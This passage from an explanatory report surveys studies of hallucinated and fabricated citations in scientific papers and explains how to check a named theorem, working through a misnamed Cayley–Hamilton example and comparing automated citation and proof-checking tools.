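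| Collection | Contents | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Projecting these trends to the end of the year gives 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative, because their method tolerates spelling mistakes and looks only for titles that don't exist. But it assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without language models. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, caution that some unmatched references may be real works that the databases don't cover.

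The evidence that language models are responsible is indirect but fairly strong. The failure rate was stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. It was also higher in arXiv fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (correlation 0.44). Most affected papers contain only a few references that failed the search. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1 points.

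The false references also credit some people more than others. Their listed authors were 22% less likely than those of real references to match anyone's publication record, so many are probably invented too. Those who matched a real researcher had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references, and they more often had male names. This resembles the conjectured tendency of models to default to famous names when uncertain, although these are names of authors, not theorems. It is unclear whether the false credit has affected anyone's career.

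People who cite nonexistent papers tend to be less established. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained such citations had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors in a matched comparison group. Zhao and colleagues think less experienced authors may find it harder to recognize a false reference because they know the literature less well.

The arXiv sample includes mathematics, but Zhao and colleagues give their estimate for it only in a chart. They report markedly higher rates in the social sciences and computer science, so the rate for mathematics is probably below arXiv's overall 0.39%. They also warn that their matching is less reliable for heavily mathematical documents.

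### A stricter count in medicine

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central for *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. Each of these references had an identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier didn't match the cited work and no major database contained its title. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

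According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These numbers are far lower than those Zhao and colleagues reported for the same archive. The papers in their PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers. The Lancet audit counted one affected paper in 458 in 2025. At its average of 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper, that is about 0.3 per 100 papers.

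Much of the gap probably comes from the Lancet count's stricter definition, which excludes invented references that have no identifier. That count is therefore close to a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues can include more of the invented references, but also more real ones that are hard to find.

Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the fabrications, but they mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) as possibilities. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed.

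Their group has since tested 26 language models directly. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an audit of published papers can't reveal which models fabricate references or how often. It also describes an especially bad case from the earlier audit, an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

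Measurement errors can be larger than the problem being measured. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom reference rate of 17% in surveys of AI research, but this was an artifact of how the software extracted and classified citations. A second audit, using the source files of 50 surveys, put the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%.

A smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), relied more on checking by hand. It compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. Software flagged the references it couldn't match exactly, and the researchers checked each of those themselves. They found no nonexistent titles in 2021 but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. They also found 46 references in which most of the listed authors were wrong.

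Bienz and colleagues couldn't prove that a model had produced any of these references. They also tried and failed to make ChatGPT 5 invent a whole paper, although it still added words to titles and gave wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve. Yet Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in late 2025, perhaps because more people were using models or some still used older ones.

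None of these audits describes a false reference in a particular mathematics paper. The clearest mathematical examples come from tests such as First Proof, where models invented lemmas and a paper. The audits also can't detect a real paper cited for a theorem it doesn't contain, because they check only whether cited titles exist. Zhao and colleagues believe that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented sources.

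### How false references survive

Moderators and journals remove only some of the false references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts many more manuscripts than it rejects, and an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still appeared on the site. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

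Once enough papers cite a nonexistent work, Google Scholar may give it its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. A reader who looks up a false reference there could mistake the entry for evidence that the work exists, and another author could copy it in good faith. Nobody has measured how many people these entries have misled.

### Invented scholars with real records

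Some invented authors appear repeatedly. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, tested many versions of Claude and GPT, and one of Gemini, with sets of 30 prompts that asked for fictional experts. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers about a single expert. When the prompts asked for two people, 23% of its answers included both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in up to 93% of its answers, and the GPT models most often used Elara Voss, in up to 23% of answers. Newer Claude models used Elena Vasquez much less, in 6% of answers for Sonnet 4.6 and 10% for Opus 4.7.

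Brzozowski and Chung then searched for these names in academic databases. They found 436 records on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, and two papers by "Elara Voss" on Semantic Scholar. Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository at CERN that issues a DOI for each upload. They searched it for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 records of papers supposedly published in them. The records had publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, even though the search hadn't included that name.

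This strongly suggests that a language model supplied at least some of the author names. However, 77 papers are less than 5% of the total, and the tested models did not favor the other most frequent author names. Whoever uploaded the papers also gave them false dates, which is deliberate fraud and not just a model's mistake.

The prompts asked for fictional people, so it is also unclear how often models use these names when asked for a reference. Some real people are named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, so the name alone doesn't show that a paper is fake.

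As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the Zenodo records, and they did not appear in the lists of works citing genuine papers. But each has a working DOI, so other databases could import it. A reader who checks only that the DOI works would mistake the paper for a real one.

### Rules at arXiv and conferences

In early October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the monthly total (Avasthi, 2026). The site had received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier, and Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that its moderators were struggling to keep up. Avasthi objects in a blog post that the pace of science will now depend on how much time volunteer moderators have.

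The limit may reduce their workload, but it probably won't reduce false references much, because these are spread thinly across many papers, as Zhao and colleagues found. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 report in *Nature* of a more direct measure, under which researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these meetings. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organizers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100. They issued a statement on rejecting papers for this reason.

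Rules that rely on authors to disclose their use of AI seem less effective. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied had such a rule, yet none of the papers acknowledged using AI to generate citations. One contained a link with a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, but its authors had disclosed using AI only for grammatical edits.

These measures check whether a cited work exists. They would not catch a real theorem under the wrong name or a paper that omits credit to earlier work.

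Even checking whether a reference exists requires human judgment. Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as wrong authors or nonexistent titles. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. An editor who rejected papers based on its flags alone would turn away many honest authors.

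## How to check a named theorem

To catch a real theorem under the wrong name, or a real paper cited for a theorem it doesn't contain, a reader has to compare the mathematics with a source. For a textbook theorem, this usually takes a few minutes:

1. Write out the exact statement, with its conditions, and leave out the name. If the text gives only a name, work out what the argument needs the theorem to state.
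2. Test the statement on a small case, preferably with numbers. If it fails, the statement is false as written.
3. Find the statement in a textbook or with a theorem search engine, by describing its content. If nothing turns up, treat it as an unproved claim.
4. Compare the conditions in the source with the case at hand, one by one. If any of them fails, the theorem doesn't apply.
5. Confirm the name, the person and the source, including the theorem's number in the cited work.

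The name comes late in the check because a reader who starts by looking up a wrong name will find a different theorem and may assume it is the one the text describes. Asking the chatbot again can't replace looking the theorem up, because a second prompt can itself lead to false names, as hints did in the TREAT experiments.

### A true statement with the wrong name

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the inverse of the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The chatbot answers that M² = 5M + 2I "by the spectral theorem", where I is the identity matrix, so the inverse is (M − 5I)/2.

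The equation comes from the characteristic polynomial, which for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is x² − (a + d)x + (ad − bc). For M, this is x² − 5x − 2. The chatbot's equation substitutes M for x and sets the result equal to zero. Without the theorem's name, the general statement is that every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic polynomial.

M² has rows (7, 10) and (15, 22), and 5M has rows (5, 10) and (15, 20). Their difference has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is 2I, as the chatbot said. A wrong sign would have shown up in this test, because M² and 5M − 2I differ by 4I. The same calculation with letters proves the identity for every 2 × 2 matrix. If M has rows (a, b) and (c, d), the top left entry of M² − (a + d)M + (ad − bc)I is a² + bc − (a + d)a + (ad − bc), which is zero, and the other three entries are also zero.

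It helps that M isn't symmetric. The symmetric matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) also passes the test, but it can't show whether the statement needs symmetry.

A search for "every square matrix satisfies its characteristic polynomial" leads to the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which is in most linear algebra textbooks. Its only condition here is that the matrix be square, so it applies to M. The spectral theorem, in its basic form, instead states that every symmetric matrix of real numbers has enough perpendicular eigenvectors to generate the whole space. M is not symmetric, so a student who trusted the name and checked the spectral theorem's conditions would have rejected a correct step.

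This is therefore a case of misnaming. The mistake is easy to make because the equation does follow from the spectral theorem for symmetric matrices. The inverse, with rows (−2, 1) and (1.5, −0.5), is also correct, so multiplying it by M would not have exposed the wrong name.

The credit for a theorem also needs checking. Arthur Cayley stated the Cayley–Hamilton theorem in 1858 but worked it out only for small matrices, and Georg Frobenius gave the first general proof in 1878. The theorem's name is correct, but a response that credited Cayley with the general proof would be wrong.

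### Citation checks in QED

An and colleagues built much the same procedure into QED, a system of AI agents that write and check proofs for research problems. For each result it cites, the proving agent must give the exact statement, the source (with its title, authors and the location of the result) and a check that every condition holds. A separate agent, which sees the problem and the proof but not the prover's working, then verifies that:

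- the web address leads to the source;
- the title and authors match;
- the statement is at the given location;
- the quoted statement matches the source word for word;
- the proof applies the result correctly, with all its conditions satisfied.

A proof must pass these and other preliminary checks before the system examines its argument step by step, so a bad citation can end the review early.

An and colleagues added the citation checks after finding that, without them, a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had some kind of fault. They give no figure, and they count dead links and wrong attributions as well as made-up theorems, so it is unclear how many of the faults damaged a proof.

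An and colleagues also removed parts of QED to see what would go wrong on two probability problems that the full system had solved. Without the required citation format, the prover stopped stating its cited results precisely. In some attempts it misstated a theorem and so applied it invalidly. In others it applied the theorem correctly but explained too little for an expert to check easily. Without the separate citation check, a key step in one attempt relied on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes. Readers had no way to verify this theorem, although it wasn't invented. An and colleagues describe these tests as diagnostic and don't use them to estimate error rates.

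Their strongest evidence concerns the system as a whole. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts confirmed all 17. This is a good result, especially since An and colleagues had found in earlier attempts that a model often misses flaws in its own proofs. But with only 17 accepted proofs, a verifier that was wrong about 16% of the proofs it accepted would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. They also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. Requiring word-for-word quotation could easily make the verifier reject a correct proof that paraphrases its source.

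Matching surnames is quicker than these checks, but it can miss errors. A citation to "J. H. Ravenel" passed the audit by Banerjee and Bhattacharjee this way, although the mathematician's initials are D. C. The surname is the detail that a model is most likely to get right, and a search for a famous one will nearly always find a real paper. QED's second check should catch the wrong initials, and its third should catch a lemma that isn't in the paper.

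### Searching by content

A reader checking a theorem needs to find one statement, possibly deep inside a long paper, but ordinary search engines only find the paper. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen et al., 2026) describes a public search engine for individual statements. It covers 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries. Nearly all come from arXiv papers, but 23,871 are from ProofWiki, which is more useful for textbook results.

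A language model wrote a short description of each theorem in plain English, without symbols. The search engine uses an embedding model to find the descriptions closest to the query. In a test with a small embedding model, the right theorem was among the first 20 results in 25.2% of searches when the researchers used these descriptions, compared with 9.0% when they used the original formulas.

For the main test, three research mathematicians wrote 111 queries, each describing a particular theorem from memory. The table shows how often each tool found the theorem described.

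| Tool | Right theorem in first place | Right theorem in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem search | 17.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.1% | 27.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 11.7% | 19.8% |

The search engine takes about three seconds, while the chatbots took a minute or more. The chatbots sometimes found the right theorem but gave it the wrong number, which counted as a miss. With an added step to reorder the results, the search engine put the right theorem first in 18.9% of searches.

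Even so, the search engine missed the right theorem more than half the time, so a failed search is weak evidence that a lemma is invented. A second search in different words may find it. Queries that contain only a name, such as "Landau equation", work poorly because the system is designed for longer descriptions, although the engine now repeats short queries automatically, which helps. This is another reason to search for the statement instead of the name. A reader should also check the original theorem, which appears below each description, because a short summary can leave out a condition.

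ArXiv began in 1991, so this collection is of little use for finding out who first proved an older theorem. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a better starting point. It covers 8.07 million statements from about 1,900 textbooks and from papers published in 180 journals between 1826 and 2025. Theorems often depend on definitions and assumptions from earlier pages, so Matlas traces these dependencies through each document and adds the missing information to the statement, which should make conditions easier to compare. But Ju and colleagues report no test of how accurately it does this or how often searches succeed.

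### Finding a theorem that fits

A real theorem on the right subject may still be useless for a particular proof. In *Re2Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can find a theorem that works. They took published proofs and cut them off just before a citation to an outside result. A model saw the setting and up to five preceding passages, and had to work out what kind of theorem the next step needed. It could then make one Google Scholar search, look at 20 results and open one source, from which it had to return a theorem.

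Another model judged whether the source contained the theorem and whether the theorem was sufficient for the step. Any suitable source counted, not just the one cited in the original paper. The test had 200 such gaps, 40 from each of five areas of mathematics. In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave the models the paper the original author cited, when they could obtain it.

| Model | Theorem is in the source | Theorem also fits the proof | Theorem fits, when given the cited paper |
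|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4 | 41.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 17.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Grok 4 returned a theorem that appeared in its source for 83 of the 200 gaps, but only seven of those theorems fitted the proof. Lyu and colleagues found that many of the failures were true, properly sourced statements on a closely related subject. The models had not checked details such as the conditions, the range of a parameter or the strength of the conclusion. Confirming the source alone would not have caught these failures.

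Search terms were another obstacle. In one case, a model correctly identified the need for a compactness result, but it searched using the generic term "Aubin–Lions", the name of a famous lemma, rather than the statement of the result.

The last column covers only 67 to 74 gaps per model, so small differences in it mean little. Still, the low scores suggest that search was not the only problem. The limit of one search and one source makes the main test harder than ordinary research, and newer models would probably do better. The scores also depend on the judging model. A human reviewer checked 42 cases where it had accepted a theorem from a source other than the cited one, and disagreed with three.

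*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that proof-checking agents often overlook the technical conditions of the theorems they retrieve. In the system it describes, the agent has instructions to prefer established textbooks and relevant research papers, but the system doesn't enforce exact wording or check where a cited theorem comes from.

In the student's example, the right theorem had only one condition and M clearly met it. A research lemma may have ten, some stated several pages earlier, so comparing conditions is often the slowest part of the procedure.

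### Automatic proof checkers

A program that checks whole proofs could do this comparison for every cited result, even in proofs that nobody has translated into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues first have a model rewrite the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model must copy any gaps and false claims, because repairing them would hide errors. The checker then examines each block separately. For each cited result, it must find the exact statement online and record whether each condition holds. It also looks for counterexamples. Finally, another model discards complaints about errors that the rewriting introduced.

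FirstProofGradingBench tests whether a checker can find the errors in a proof. It uses solutions from the second batch of First Proof, excluding one system whose proofs had too many errors and any solution on which the referees disagreed. The remaining 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, contain 24 distinct errors. To get credit for an error, a checker must quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 decides whether the explanation matches the referees'.

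In a single run, the block method found 66% of the 24 errors, or about 16, and 77% of its reported errors were real. When given the whole proof, the same model found 54%, or about 13, and nearly the same share of its reported errors were real. The difference of three errors is modest. Repeated runs raised the block method's detection rate to 71% but hardly improved the simpler method's.

These results may be somewhat too favorable. Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches by hand and disagreed with two. The checker's instructions also include an example of a proof that cites a result that holds almost everywhere when the proof needs it to hold everywhere. This example closely resembles ChatGPT's error on Problem 5, which appears to be one of the errors in the benchmark.

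The proofs come from systems tested in late May and early June 2026, and newer systems may make different mistakes. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten of the same problems, by that study's own grading.

A second benchmark consists of 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later corrected. Eight runs of the block method with GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of them. That miss rate is probably closer to what a reader could expect from a small model on an ordinary paper.

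Automatic checkers can also approve proofs that people reject. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The system's panel of model-based checkers had accepted all six of its proofs. The official graders gave full marks to four, but only one point out of seven to each of the other two. A separate jury of models had also scored those two proofs too high.

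A wrong theorem name is an awkward case for the block method. Under the checker's instructions on definitions, an unusual name "is NOT a defect", which is sensible when checking whether a proof is valid. But under the instructions on cited results, a result must match its source exactly. If the checker looked up the spectral theorem for the matrix M, it might report a misapplied theorem and so reject a sound step. Or it might treat the name as a slip that any reader could repair, in which case the wrong name might stay in the text.

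### Blind spots and costs

The costs below are the researchers' reported figures or are calculated from their totals. QED's cost includes finding the proof, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a small case | Wrong names, credit and sources; statements that fail only in larger cases | Usually a few minutes |
| Matching surnames or titles | Invented lemmas credited to real authors; failed conditions | Almost nothing |
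| Theorem search | More than half of the theorems in its test; failed conditions, unless the reader compares them | About 3 seconds per search |
| QED | Wrong conventional names; ideas used without credit | About $50 to $1,000 per solved project |
| Block method | Wrong names; missing credit; about a third of the errors in its benchmark | About $0.17 per competition proof or $0.97 per research paper, for each run with GPT-5.4 mini |

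For comparison, a run that gives GPT-5.4 mini the whole text at once costs about 2 cents for a competition proof and 9 cents for a paper.

None of the automatic methods reliably checks whether a theorem has been given its usual name. QED compares the statement with the source, so it could accept the Cayley–Hamilton theorem under the name "spectral theorem" if the quotation and page number were correct. For now, a person has to check the name against a textbook.

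Citation checkers also can't detect a source that was used but not cited. Abouzaid and colleagues found that several solutions to Schwartz's problem about strips of triangles followed his earlier paper closely, in places line by line. The solutions reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited the paper. Searching for unusual terms like these is one way to find an uncredited source.
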